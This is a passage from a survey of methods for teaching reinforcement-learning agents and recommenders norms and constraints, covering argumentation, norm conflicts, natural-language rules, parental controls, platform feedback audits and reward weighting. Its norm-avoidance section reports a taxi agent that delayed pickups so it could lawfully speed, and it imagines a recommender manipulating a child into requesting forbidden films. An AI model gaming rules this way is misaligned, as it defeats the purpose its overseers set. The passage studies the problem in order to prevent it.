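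ARIA starts with a single argument, which represents performing the action. It searches for a network of attacks between this argument and the features, changing one attack at a time. It ranks networks by how many of the recorded decisions they predict correctly, and breaks ties in favor of fewer attacks. To explain a decision, it keeps only the features present in that case and reports the ones that defend or defeat the action.

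One test used judgements from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare. The network predicted 98.4% of the test decisions correctly. In one case, it chose to spare two people crossing legally over five crossing illegally. The explanation was that the two were crossing legally and that the number of children was the same either way.

On six standard datasets, ARIA's average accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 89.5% for a support vector machine, a common type of classifier. This advantage comes from a single dataset, on heart disease. On the other five, ARIA averaged 93.9% and the support vector machine 95.9%. ARIA was more accurate on three datasets and less accurate on three, and it trailed most on the wine data, by about 7 points. Unlike the support vector machine, ARIA produces a model that people can read.

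However, these datasets concern subjects such as wine, flowers and medical diagnoses, so they provide little evidence about norms. Records of behaviour also do not show whether people had a good reason to depart from a norm. If most drivers speed at night, the algorithm could treat night-time as an exception to the speed limit. Alcaraz evaluated ARIA and π-NoCCHIO separately, so it is still unclear how well an agent behaves when it follows exceptions extracted this way.

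### When every action breaks a norm

Sometimes no available action complies with every norm. For example, a car may come up behind an obstacle on a road where it must not stop and must not cross the solid line. An earlier version of Neufeld's supervisor, published in 2021, removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. If every action is forbidden, the supervisor scores each one by how much of the normative system it violates and allows only those with the lowest score.

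Alcaraz points out that this approach considers only the current step. Suppose waiting behind the obstacle would break the no-stopping rule at each of five steps, while crossing the line would break one rule once. At the first step, each option breaks one rule, so the supervisor may treat them as equal. An agent that has learned to predict total violations predicts five from waiting and one from crossing, so it crosses. It can also accept a violation now to avoid a worse situation later, or stay out of such situations altogether.

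For this to work, distant violations must count as much as immediate ones. Alcaraz recommends not discounting violations when a task has a definite end, but reports a discount factor of 0.99 for the taxi experiments. With that factor, a violation 60 steps away counts 55% as much as an immediate one, which gives the agent a reason to postpone violations it could have avoided.

Counting violations also treats all norms as equally important. Alcaraz suggests either weighting the norms or ranking them. With weights, many minor violations can outweigh a serious one. If a parking offence has a weight of 1 and endangering a pedestrian has a weight of 5, the agent would endanger a pedestrian to avoid six parking offences. With a ranking, the agent would never endanger someone to avoid parking offences, but it would commit any number of them to avoid a tiny increase in danger. Choosing between weights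 and a ranking is itself a moral judgement that someone has to make before training.

### Rules in plain language

Logical formulas and networks of arguments require expertise that most parents and doctors lack. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) trained agents to follow constraints written in ordinary English. They created HazardWorld, a benchmark in which an agent must collect reward while obeying a written constraint.

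The agent has two parts. A constraint interpreter reads the text and works out which states are forbidden and when. For example, "Once you have stepped in water, stay off the grass" forbids grass only after the agent has stepped in water. A policy network then uses this information to choose actions. Because the interpreter is separate, the agent can apply what it has learned about language to new tasks.

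The agent also has to recognise the same rule in different words, such as "Don't walk on the lawn with wet feet". *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) argues that earlier methods had limited ability to do this because they typically used recurrent networks, an older type of neural network for processing text. They also often needed an expert to define a cost function that determines when the agent has broken the rule. The paper instead uses language models already trained on large amounts of text to understand the constraint and infer the cost.

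Violation counts alone do not show how well an agent interprets new wordings. An agent may misread a rule and still obey it by chance, because the forbidden action was not worth taking anyway. It may also interpret a rule correctly but fail to learn how to comply. Researchers can separate interpretation from compliance by checking the interpreter's output against the intended meaning before looking at the agent's behaviour. Someone must still specify that meaning for the test cases, even if the agent can be trained without it. If the inferred cost is the only measure, an agent that perfectly obeys a misread rule will appear to commit no violations.

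Some rules apply to a whole sequence of actions, which makes it hard to tell which step was at fault. *From Text to Trajectory* (2024) uses credit assignment to work out how much each step contributed to the outcome, and describes itself as the first work to do so in safe reinforcement learning. Chirra and colleagues, also in 2024, faced a similar problem when they inferred the cost of individual steps from a single label for an episode.

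*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) extends the idea to agents that produce text. It uses a constrained Markov decision process in which the state is a text, such as the conversation so far, and the action is the agent's next output. A function M translates each written rule into a cost function, and the agent has to keep the expected total cost within a set limit. Most of the difficulty is in this translation. For the rule "Do not reveal private data", it has to specify whether an employee's work address is private, and whether repeating a phone number to the person who supplied it counts as revealing it.

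Alcaraz suggests that a language model could also be used only to extract facts from images or text, while π-NoCCHIO applies explicit norms to those facts. People could then inspect the norms and the reasoning, although a mistake about the facts would lead to the wrong conclusion. Alcaraz notes that this approach would need more computing power and be harder to set up than simple hand-written tests.

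### Norm avoidance

An agent can interpret a rule correctly and never violate it, yet still defeat its purpose. In the second taxi experiment, the speed limit did not apply to a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening, because the taxi counted as running late. There was no penalty for waiting without a passenger, so the agent delayed the pickup until evening and then drove fast.

Alcaraz uses the term "norm avoidance" for cases where an agent brings about an exception to a norm so that it can do what the norm would otherwise forbid. For example, a person might adopt a dog during a Covid-19 lockdown to be allowed outside. Similarly, if a parent forbids horror films unless the child asks for one, a recommender could show the child trailers that make such a request more likely.

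The formal definition applies when an agent acts contrary to a norm while an exception is in force. Alcaraz gives two legitimate excuses:

- Something other than the agent caused the exception, and the agent cannot reach its goal while complying with the norm.
- The exception arose while the agent was pursuing a goal by permitted means, and it had no compliant way to reach that goal without causing the exception.

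The thesis's literal wording requires both excuses at once, but in its examples either one is enough. An agent counts as responsible for an exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have.

Alcaraz considers it unrealistic to expect designers to write norms without such loopholes, because serious flaws in software often go unnoticed. The thesis instead proposes three agents that each follow a list of priorities. An agent considers a lower priority only when its options are equally good on all the higher ones. The table shows how often each agent behaved correctly in six small test cases.

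| Agent | Priorities, highest first | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Reward | 1 of 6 |
| Lex | Avoid violations; comply with norms for whose exceptions it is responsible; reward | 4 of 6 |
| Lex-C | As Lex, but before reward: reach goals; comply with all norms, even when an exception applies | 5 of 6 |
| Lex-O | As Lex-C, but may use an exception that arose while it was pursuing another legitimate goal | 6 of 6 |

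In one case, a tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is behind schedule. It could wait at a stop to collect more passengers and then speed to make up the time, but all three proposed agents depart on time. In another case, a car may drive on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the road, but a longer route complies with the norm. Lex drives on the pavement because it did not cause the obstacle. Lex-C and Lex-O take the longer route.

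Lex-C and Lex-O differ only in a case about electricity. A household may buy from the national grid only if it has used less than its optimal share of a common supply. It gives some of its share to its neighbours, which is one of its goals, and this also entitles it to buy cheap electricity and store it. Lex-O buys the electricity and Lex-C does not. Alcaraz considers buying it correct but accepts that others may disagree, and by their judgement Lex-C would have the perfect score instead.

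The perfect score is limited evidence because Alcaraz constructed the six cases from the same distinctions that the agents use. Each case has only a few states, and the outcome of every action is certain. The comparison with the reward-only agent is also not very informative, since that agent ignores norms and violates them in three of the cases. A better comparison would be an agent that avoids violations but has no protection against norm avoidance, like the taxi that waited for evening. Lex should prevent that behaviour, because waiting made the exception more likely, but Alcaraz did not repeat the taxi experiment with Lex.

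Lex-C and Lex-O also require someone to label which outcomes count as goals. None of the three agents can handle collusion, in which two agents create exceptions for each other and neither is responsible for the exception it uses.

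## How people tell an agent its limits

Every method described so far needs input from a person, whether marks on films, demonstrations, ratings or a written rule. In experiments, a program can stand in for the teacher and give 50,000 answers, but a parent has only a phone or a television and a few minutes to spare. No algorithm can learn a distinction that the parent can't express through the interface.

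### The film demonstration of 2018

Balakrishnan and colleagues demonstrated their film recommender at a conference in Stockholm in July 2018. In VentureBeat's account, a parent would mark example films and set a slider to balance the parent's principles against the child's preferences. The slider corresponds to the trade-off weight σ (0 for constraint only, 1 for reward only).

Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Decision-making And Explanation Of A Recommendation*, an IBM patent application, list what the screen can show:

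- the value of σ,
- the context of the current decision,
- the choice that the constraint alone would lead to,
- the choice that the reward alone would lead to, and
- the final decision, including which policy produced it.

Seeing both choices side by side helps a parent, because any difference between them shows that the rule conflicts with the child's taste.

The slider's effect is less clear because the application describes two versions. In one, σ is the weight in the weighted sum explained earlier. In the other, the agent makes two lists of estimates for all the options, one for the reward and one for the constraint, and σ is a threshold for the distance between the lists. The agent follows only the constraint if the distance is greater than σ, and only the reward if it is smaller.

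The agent can violate the constraint even if it follows the reward only when the two lists are similar, though the application argues otherwise. Suppose the lists agree on 99 of 100 films, and the last is a horror film that the child would love, with a reward estimate of 0.95 and a constraint estimate of 0.05. The distance between the lists, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is only 0.09. With σ at 0.1, a setting close to "constraint only", the agent would follow the reward and recommend the horror film. In the weighted sum, the same setting would give that film a score of just 0.14.

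The system can also explain its recommendations. It multiplies each feature of the film by the weight it has learned for that feature and lists the features with the highest results, such as "comedy" and "family". This list shows a parent why the system recommended a film, but not why it withheld one, because features that count against a film rank last. To check that the system has learned the rule about horror, a parent would also need to see the lowest-ranked features.

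In VentureBeat's account, the parent controls the slider, but the patent application lets an "entity", which can be a person or a computer, set σ. It also uses "entity" for whoever receives and rates the recommendations, and suggests that end users could use the explanations to modify the constraint. In a family, the end user is the child, who could move the slider to 1. The service would have to lock those settings, for example with a PIN.

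The simulated agent did fairly well with 50 marked films per user, which a parent could mark in about eight minutes at ten seconds per film. Francesca Rossi, who led the research, told VentureBeat that the team had also tried examples that express priorities instead of a simple yes or no. The published results come from simulated teachers, so they don't show whether parents would mark films consistently or set the slider as they intended.

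### Buttons on a feed

On large video platforms, people mostly state their limits by reacting to individual recommendations. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested how well this worked on YouTube in *Does this button work?* (2022). Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video, and Mozilla randomly assigned them to groups. For four of the groups, pressing the button sent one of YouTube's own feedback signals, such as "Not interested". For a control group, it sent nothing. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the experiment ran from December 2021 to June 2022 with 22,722 participants, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video.

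Mozilla then compared each rejected video with the videos YouTube recommended to the same person afterwards. Twenty-four research assistants judged 44,434 of these pairs and called a recommendation bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. Tubefilter (2022) reported that the bad share was 39% in the control group and 22% in the group whose button sent "Don't recommend channel". That button therefore prevented about 43% of bad recommendations.

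The assistants mostly judged pairs chosen to cover a wide range of predicted similarity, so the 39% does not represent an ordinary feed. Using a statistical model, Mozilla estimated that about 2.3% of all recommendations in the control group were bad. The comparison between groups is more informative than the absolute rates.

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) tested the same controls with simulated users in August 2022. Each simulated user watched 40 videos on a political or religious topic, then tried 40 times to get rid of the topic, using one method throughout. The table compares the two studies.

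| YouTube control | Bad recommendations prevented, Mozilla | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for watched videos, 30% for recommended ones |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The results for "Not interested" are hard to compare because the studies measured different things. Mozilla's participants rejected about five videos each, went on using YouTube as usual, and may have watched similar videos in the meantime. The simulated users pressed the button whenever their topic appeared on the homepage and watched nothing else. The 88% figure is therefore closer to what a very persistent person could achieve, and the 11% figure is closer to what a typical person gets. The higher figure also comes from a small sample of five simulated users per topic,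 with ten homepage recommendations each. None of the methods had a significant effect on the recommendations YouTube shows beside videos.

Some of the disappointment with YouTube's feedback buttons comes from what people expect them to do. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* gives the example of someone who rejected a video about the scariest twist endings in horror films. YouTube later recommended one about the scariest opening scenes, from the same channel. If the person meant "no horror", the button failed. But YouTube told Gizmodo that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because this could create echo chambers. The button for rejecting a channel has a narrower purpose and serves it better. In Mozilla's data, it reduced the rejected channel's share of recommendations from about 0.4% to 0.1%.

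In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, a more recent study of TikTok, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) created accounts that watched every cooking video they were offered, then copied each account's history to several new ones. The copies started with the same history but behaved differently, so the researchers could attribute later differences between their feeds to that behaviour. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it, and 4.75% for those that marked each cooking video "Not Interested". The last figure was not significantly different from that for an account that had never shown any interest in cooking.

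The button reduced content on the topic significantly more than skipping did in ten of 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In the other five, the two didn't differ significantly.

Kaplan and colleagues then had some of the accounts watch their old topic again. For accounts that had only skipped videos, the topic returned in all five cooking runs, four of five fitness runs and two of five sports betting runs. It returned less often for accounts that had used "Not Interested".

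This is reasonable behaviour for a system that treats every signal as evidence of what the user likes, since people change their minds. But it makes the button a poor way to state a limit, because the system combines the press with viewing time in a single estimate, and later viewing can outweigh it. If a parent marks horror clips as "Not Interested" on a child's phone and the child watches the next few to the end, the feed may fill with horror again. A constraint that is independent of the reward avoids this problem.

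These figures may not hold for long, because platforms keep changing their systems. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that findings about TikTok are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date.

A button also has no effect if people don't find it. In a survey of American adults, Liu, Wu and Resnick found that 44% didn't know that YouTube had a "Not interested" button, and about 65% didn't know about "Don't recommend channel". On TikTok, users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video to find the button. Placement can make a large difference. Mozilla's participants gave feedback 80 times per 1,000 videos watched if they had the extra button and 37 times if they didn't. The difference was statistically significant only when a few very active people, who made the data noisy, were excluded, which lowered the figures to 50 and 23.

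### Topics and typed requests

Since late 2025, some platforms have let people name topics instead of reacting to one video at a time. Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm" for its video feed, Reels, in December 2025. According to Hypebeast's *Instagram Launches “Your Algorithm” Controls for Reels* (2025), users first see a summary a language model has written about them, such as "Lately you've been into creativity, sports hype, fitness motivation, and skateboarding". They can boost or mute topics listed below the summary and type in others. Meta's *User Control* lists "Your Algorithm" and "Dear Algo", the equivalent on Threads, as ways to ask for more or less of a topic.

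Unlike a "Not interested" button, this lets people state a limit before they encounter the content. It also shows them part of what the system has inferred about them. For example, a parent might find "scary movies" in the summary on a child's phone.

Meta says that recommendations adjust in real time, according to SpaceDaily's *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025). A reporter's test in Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* gives this some support, as the feed changed surprisingly quickly after the reporter asked for snowboarding. However, Instagram had labelled a skiing clip "snowboarding". Someone who had asked for more snowboarding would hardly mind, but if a parent had muted horror, the same kind of error would let through a horror clip with another label.

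One person's impression is also much weaker evidence than the audits of YouTube and TikTok. Those audits suggest measuring how much of a muted topic remains after a few hundred videos, and whether the topic returns when the user watches a clip that slipped through.

Researchers had built recommenders that work from users' stated wishes long before this. *Blended Recommending* (2015) presents MyMovieMixer, a film recommender in which users select criteria such as genre and give each one a weight. The list of films updates as soon as they change a setting, so they can see what each weight does. The weights only influence the ranking, and the researchers contrast this with strict filters, which remove everything that doesn't match. A parent who wants no horror needs a filter, though a weight is better for a preference such as "more comedies".

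*Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization* (Kapoor, Keswani and colleagues, 2018) describes a prototype news feed that lets users set limits on the balance between liberal and conservative articles. The prototype shows the constrained feed beside an ordinary one, so users can see what the constraint has changed. None of the commercial controls described above offer this comparison.

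### One rule stated in different ways

The table shows what each interface would leave unclear about the seemingly complete instruction "No horror for my twelve-year-old." One of these interfaces is the age filter that many streaming services offer as a parental control.

| Interface | What the parent does | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Marks films as suitable or unsuitable | Whether the objection is to horror, to violence or to something else the films share |
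| Button | Rejects a horror video when it appears | Whether the objection is to the video, the channel or the topic |
| Slider | Sets how much the rule counts | How many horror films will get through |
| Topic list | Mutes "horror" or asks for less of it | What the service labels as horror, and whether "less" can mean "none" |
| Sentence | Types the rule | Where horror begins, and whether the rule ends on the child's thirteenth birthday |
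| Age filter | Sets the highest permitted rating | Very little, but it is a different rule |

The age filter is a hard constraint and the easiest to predict, but it is less accurate. It blocks serious dramas with a high age rating and lets through ghost stories with a low one.

A sentence takes the least effort and can express the most, including exceptions such as "unless I'm watching too". But the system then has to translate it into a cost or a list of forbidden films, and the parent doesn't see how. If the parent marks example films instead, the system knows for certain what the parent thinks of each one but has to guess the rule behind them. The two methods work well together, because the parent can use a sentence to identify the feature that matters and a few examples to show where the boundary lies.

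A parent can't express this rule with a slider. The slider only sets the strength of a rule that the parent has already taught in some other way, and its numbers have no fixed meaning. A setting of σ = 0.5 worked well for films but not for warfarin. It would be more useful to label each position with the expected number of forbidden films per hundred recommendations and the titles that moving the slider would add.

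In each case, the system could show the parent how it has interpreted the parent's limits before the child starts using it. It is better to show the films that the system finds hardest to classify, such as a horror comedy, an animated ghost story and a violent thriller, and ask about each, than to show a random preview of what the child would see. If one in 250 recommendations broke those limits, a random preview of 100 films would contain no mistake about two thirds of the time. Lindner and colleagues' method chooses its questions in much the same way.

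The system could also state the rule back in words that the parent can correct directly, for example "I will hide films labelled horror, including comedies, until you change this". This summary is only useful if it describes what the filter does. If a language model writes the summary and a separate model chooses the films, the summary may not match the choices, and the parent would approve a rule that the system doesn't follow. The preview of difficult films would catch some of these mismatches.

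### When people disagree about the limit

Parents and children often disagree about films. Most feeds handle this badly because the parent's "Not interested" and the child's viewing come from the same account, and the feed can't distinguish them. The 2018 design avoids this problem by learning the parent's rule separately from the child's tastes, but this protects the rule only as long as the parent alone controls σ.

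Giving the parent full control isn't always right either. Young people may have good reasons to want limits of their own. Mozilla describes a participant who was coming out as transgender and kept getting videos that described their transition as a mental illness. A teenager in that position might want to block videos that a parent wants them to see, or find videos that the parent has blocked. A system can't decide whether a rule is fair, but it could at least tell children which rules apply to them and let them ask for an exception.

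When the parties disagree only about what to leave out, the system can simply combine their prohibitions. If the parent forbids horror, the child mutes football and the platform bans graphic violence, the feed can leave out all three. Conflicts are harder to resolve when one party insists on showing or seeing what another wants to exclude. Someone then has to rank the parties, as in Alcaraz's system for taxis.

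Adults who set limits for themselves face a similar conflict. Nicholas Mattei, one of the film recommender's designers, told VentureBeat that users might ask to spend less time on their phones, but said of such limits, "if you can express them, you can also override them". One possible remedy is to let a friend or relative control the limits. A milder one would be a delay, so that a user who lifts a limit at midnight has to wait until morning for the change to take effect.

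The platform also has its own interests. Social Media Today's *Instagram rolls out algorithm control option to all English speaking users* points out that recommended Reels drive Instagram's growth in user engagement, so letting people choose what they see could reduce how much they watch. According to the article, the effect will probably be small because most people never use such settings. Engadget notes that users can't ask for fewer ads. YouTube's concern about echo chambers is a more principled reason to limit user control, and it has some merit for political news, but it is hard to see how it applies to horror films.

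### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act covers platforms that publish material uploaded by their users, such as YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Article 27 requires them to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria by which they recommend content and any options users have to change those criteria. If a platform offers several versions of its feed, users must be able to switch between them easily from the feed itself. Article 38 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a version not based on profiling.

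These articles don't require a platform to let users exclude a topic, and they set no standard for how well a button must work. A feed without profiling may also be unsuitable for children. It won't learn from a child lingering on horror clips, but it may still show them if they are popular.

Under Article 28, platforms that minors can use must take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission recommends that platforms give more weight to what minors explicitly say they want to see than to signals inferred from their behaviour. The guidelines aren't binding, but they address the problem that Kaplan and colleagues found on TikTok, where renewed viewing could undo an explicit "Not Interested".

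Another EU law, the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, requires video-sharing platforms to provide, where appropriate, parental control systems for content that may harm minors' development. The end user must control these systems. The directive also covers subscription film services, which mostly fall outside the articles on recommendations described above because they choose their own catalogue. These services must ensure that minors don't normally see harmful programmes, but they can do so with age checks or other technical measures, and they don't have to let parents teach the recommender a rule of their own.

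## Weighing a learned constraint against reward

An agent that has learned a constraint must still weigh it against the reward. The film recommender uses a weighted sum of the two, which is straightforward when each recommendation is independent of the others. When actions affect what happens later, the designer can add the constraint at several stages of learning, and the choice of stage affects both what the agent does and how well people can understand its behavior.

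### Data, reward or policy

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, study an agent that receives the ordinary reward directly but has to learn the constraint from demonstrations. They describe three ways of combining the two:

- The designer can combine the data. An agent trained on the reward alone produces its own demonstrations, which go into one collection with those of permitted behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning then finds a single reward function for the whole collection.
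- The designer can combine the rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning turns the demonstrations of permitted behaviour into a reward function, and the agent learns one policy for the sum of this and the ordinary reward. MESC-IRL works in a similar way.
- The designer can combine the policies. The agent learns one policy for the ordinary reward and another for the learned one, and a program called an orchestrator picks one of them at each step.

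All three methods can use a trade-off weight. Noothigattu and colleagues chose to combine policies because an observer can then see which policy is acting at each step. When an agent with a single policy turns away from something forbidden, an observer cannot tell whether it did so because of the constraint or because the reward lay in the other direction. The researchers did not test whether the other two methods perform better or worse.

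Combining data looks like the weakest option, because inverse reinforcement learning assumes that all demonstrators want the same thing. If half of them seek something out and the other half avoid it, the two preferences may cancel out.

A different drawback of combining policies is that it can miss the best compromise. Suppose action A scores 10 for reward and 0 for the constraint, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 8 for both. With equal weights, C has the highest average, 8 against 5 for A and B. But the reward policy picks A and the constrained policy picks B, so the orchestrator cannot choose C. An agent trained on the sum of the rewards would learn to choose C.

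### Pac-Man without eating ghosts

Noothigattu and colleagues tested their orchestrator on Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Two capsules in the maze each make the ghosts "scared" for 40 frames. Scared ghosts move at half speed, and the player can eat them for 200 points each. The constraint was not to eat ghosts, so obeying it means giving up those points.

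The researchers put the highest possible score at 2,170: 970 points for dots, 500 for winning and 800 for eating four ghosts, minus at least 100 for the steps taken. An agent that eats no ghosts can score at most 1,370.

The researchers would have preferred demonstrations from humans but generated them with a program. They trained a player with an extra penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, then replaced 3% of its moves with random ones to imitate human error. The learner saw 100 of these games but not the penalty. It had to find a reward for each of four events, the same four that the game rewards or punishes, apart from the cost of each step. Eating a ghost was one of the four, so the learner didn't have to discover which kind of event mattered.

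Rewards learned this way have no natural scale. Noothigattu and colleagues rescaled them so that their absolute values added up to about the same total as those of the game's rewards. The table shows the results if the totals match exactly. The third column comes from a check in which the learner saw 100 games by a player without the constraint.

| Event | Reward in the game | Learned from ordinary play | Learned from constrained play |
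|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Winning | 500 | 122 | 53 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | 249 | −930 |
| Losing | −500 | −837 | −225 |

The learner clearly recognised that the demonstrators avoided ghosts, but the third column shows that the sizes of learned rewards are unreliable. According to the researchers, these rewards lead to almost the same play as the true ones, yet they make a dot worth about a fifth of its real value. The error matters little for an agent that follows only the learned reward, but it affects a weighted sum, which depends on the sizes of the rewards.

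Over 100 games, the reward policy averaged 1,675.86 points, with a best score of 2,144. The constrained policy averaged 1,268.52 points and ate three ghosts in total. Obeying the constraint lowered the average score by about 407 points, or 24%. The loss would probably be larger for a stronger player, because the reward policy averaged only 77% of its maximum possible score, while the constrained policy averaged 93% of its own.

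The orchestrator is a contextual bandit whose two options are the policies. It knows only the distance to the nearest scared ghost, and it chooses by Thompson sampling. After each step, it receives

λ × (r_C + γV_C) + (1 − λ) × (r_R + γV_R).

Here r_R is the game's reward for that step, and r_C is the learned constraint reward. V_R is the discounted total of game rewards that the reward policy would collect from the next state onward, V_C is the corresponding total of learned rewards for the constrained policy, and γ is the discount factor. λ ranges from 0, where only the game's reward counts, to 1, where only the constraint does, which is the reverse of σ in the film recommender.

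For each value of λ, the researchers trained the orchestrator for 100 games and tested it for another 100. The agent ate many ghosts at values up to 0.215 and almost none above 0.22. At moderate values, it learned to use the constrained policy whenever a ghost was scared and the reward policy the rest of the time. This makes sense because the agent can break the rule only when a ghost is edible, and anyone watching can understand the pattern.

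The experiment is a better test of transparency than of performance. The constrained policy alone came within about 100 points of its ceiling, so the orchestrator had little to improve. Noothigattu and colleagues expect orchestration to help when demonstrators show what to avoid but don't do the task well, or when parts of the task are too dangerous or costly to demonstrate. Their simulated demonstrators played well throughout the maze, so the experiment did not test that expectation.

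### Why the behaviour jumps

A simple calculation explains why there is a sudden switch. If we look only at the step on which Pac-Man eats a ghost, the weighted sum changes by

200 × (1 − λ) − 930 × λ = 200 − 1,130λ.

The net value of eating a ghost is positive when λ is below about 0.18 and negative above it. Every ghost brings the same reward and the same penalty, so they all stop being worth eating at the same value of λ. The film recommender's violations rose more gradually with σ because some forbidden films bring much more reward than others.

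Weighted sums can also skip intermediate behaviour when the rewards vary. Suppose a player scores 1,300 points without eating ghosts, 1,450 with one ghost and 1,700 with two. Eating one ghost beats eating none only if the penalty per ghost is below 150, and it beats eating two only if the penalty is above 250. No penalty does both, so someone who would accept one ghost per game cannot get that behaviour by adjusting the weight. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) state the general rule in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*. If we plot every possible policy by its average reward and average violations, a weighted sum can find only policies on the convex hull, the outline that a rubber band stretched around the points would form. The one-ghost policy lies inside it.

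An agent could average one ghost per game by eating none in half its games and two in the other half, which is different from eating one in every game. Singh and colleagues tested this difference in Craftax, a survival game in which harmful acts, such as killing harmless animals for food, can earn points. One group of agents learned from a weighted sum. Another learned from a score that counted only while the current episode stayed within its budget of one violation. Among agents with the same average score, those trained on the weighted sum averaged 2.20 violations in their worst tenth of episodes and those trained with the budget averaged 1.04, a difference that did not show in the averages over all episodes.

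The one-step calculation for Pac-Man puts the switch too low, at 0.18 instead of between 0.215 and 0.22. One possible reason is that the researchers say only that they made the totals "similar", so the true penalty may not be 930. At about 720, the calculation would give the right answer. (It would also do so if the reward kept its full weight instead of being multiplied by 1 − λ, since 200/930 is 0.215, but this contradicts the published formula.)

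The calculation also leaves out V_C and V_R, which could move the switch in either direction. A step towards a scared ghost barely lowers V_C, because the constrained policy would turn away before eating it. The orchestrator therefore underestimates the danger of chasing ghosts. But passing up a ghost barely lowers V_R, because the reward policy would eat it on the next step, so the orchestrator also underestimates the points it loses by obeying the constraint. Both errors arise because each value describes what would happen if one policy stayed in control, whereas the orchestrator keeps switching between them.

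The value of λ at which the switch occurs is specific to this experiment, because demonstrations without violations set only a minimum for the penalty. With a penalty of 2,000 instead of 930, the one-step calculation would put the switch at 0.09. Designers therefore have to find a suitable λ by testing the agent, and repeat the search whenever they relearn the constraint.

### Shaping the reward with ordinary behaviour

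In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2018) add the constraint to the reward but don't need demonstrations of the agent's own task. To train a shopping robot, they would use recordings of people walking around any shopping district. They assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing, so an action that people almost never take is probably wrong, and one that they nearly always take is probably expected.

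The algorithm first estimates from the recordings how likely people are to take each action in each state. It then adjusts the agent's reward in two cases:

- If the agent is more likely than people to take an action, and people hardly ever take it, the agent receives a penalty.
- If the agent is less likely than people to take an action, and people usually take it, the agent receives a bonus for taking it.

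In both cases, the size of the adjustment is a weight chosen by the designer multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's behaviour and people's. Suppose people take an action 1% of the time. Treating the action as a yes-or-no choice, an agent that takes it 60% of the time receives a penalty of about 2.1 times the weight. The penalty falls to about 0.14 times the weight at 10% and to zero at 1%. The constraint is soft and weakens as the agent becomes more compliant, so an agent with enough to gain may keep violating it occasionally.

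Wu and Lin tested the method on three simulated tasks. In the first, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten grid to fetch milk. The grid has 16 babies on it, five of them crying, and the reward does not depend on them. The robot can reach the milk in 18 steps by 48,620 different routes, so it has many ways to take the babies into account. The simulated people moved at random, except that they usually avoided quiet babies and comforted crying ones. With ethics shaping, the robot stepped on fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones than the simulated people did, and it learned to reach the milk about as quickly as it did without shaping.

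The other two tasks involve driving on a busy road. When the car had to avoid injured cats, shaping significantly reduced the number it hit without a significant change in reward or collisions. When the car had to pick up elderly people with dementia stranded in traffic, shaping led it to rescue many more of them but earn slightly less reward, because it had to change lanes to reach them. Wu and Lin report the best results over several settings, including different weights for the penalty and bonus, so the tests don't show how well the method works with weights chosen in advance.

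The simulated people also make the problem easier than it would be with real people. In the milk task they had no habits apart from the ethical rules, so every strong pattern in their behaviour was ethical. Real people rarely walk backwards or sit on the floor of a shop, and the algorithm could treat these acts as unethical. Wu and Lin ask for recordings of people with many different goals to reduce such errors, but this doesn't remove habits that nearly everyone shares. These recordings also can't teach an agent a rule that only some people follow. For example, recordings of what most people watch would not reveal that one parent forbids horror films.

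### Computing a weight that is large enough

When a constraint must always come first, the designer needs to give it a weight large enough that no reward can outweigh it. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar show how to compute such a weight in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021). They call the process ethical embedding and illustrate it with a small simulation, the public civility game.

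The agent has three reward functions: R₀ for its own task, R_N for penalties when it breaks a norm, and R_E for praiseworthy actions. A policy is ethical if it achieves both the best possible total of R_N and the best possible total of R_E. It is "ethical-optimal" if it also earns the most R₀ of all ethical policies. The agent learns from the combined reward

R₀ + w × (R_N + R_E).

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that, if an ethical policy exists, some weight w makes every optimal policy for this combined reward ethical-optimal. An unethical policy may earn more R₀ than the best ethical policy, but it falls short on R_N or R_E, so a large enough w makes its combined reward lower. With finitely many states and actions, only finitely many policies need checking, and the largest weight required for any of them works for all.

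For example, suppose the best ethical policy earns a reward of 7 without violations. A policy that earns 10 with one violation is worse when w is above 3. A policy that earns 8 and commits a violation in one run out of ten is worse only when 8 − 0.1w is less than 7, so w must be above 10. A rare violation can therefore need a larger weight than a certain one, even if the agent gains less from it, because the weight must exceed the gain in reward per expected violation.

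Their algorithm avoids checking every policy by computing only the part of the convex hull that weights of this form can reach. It then identifies the ethical-optimal policies there and finds a w that makes them better than the others from every state.

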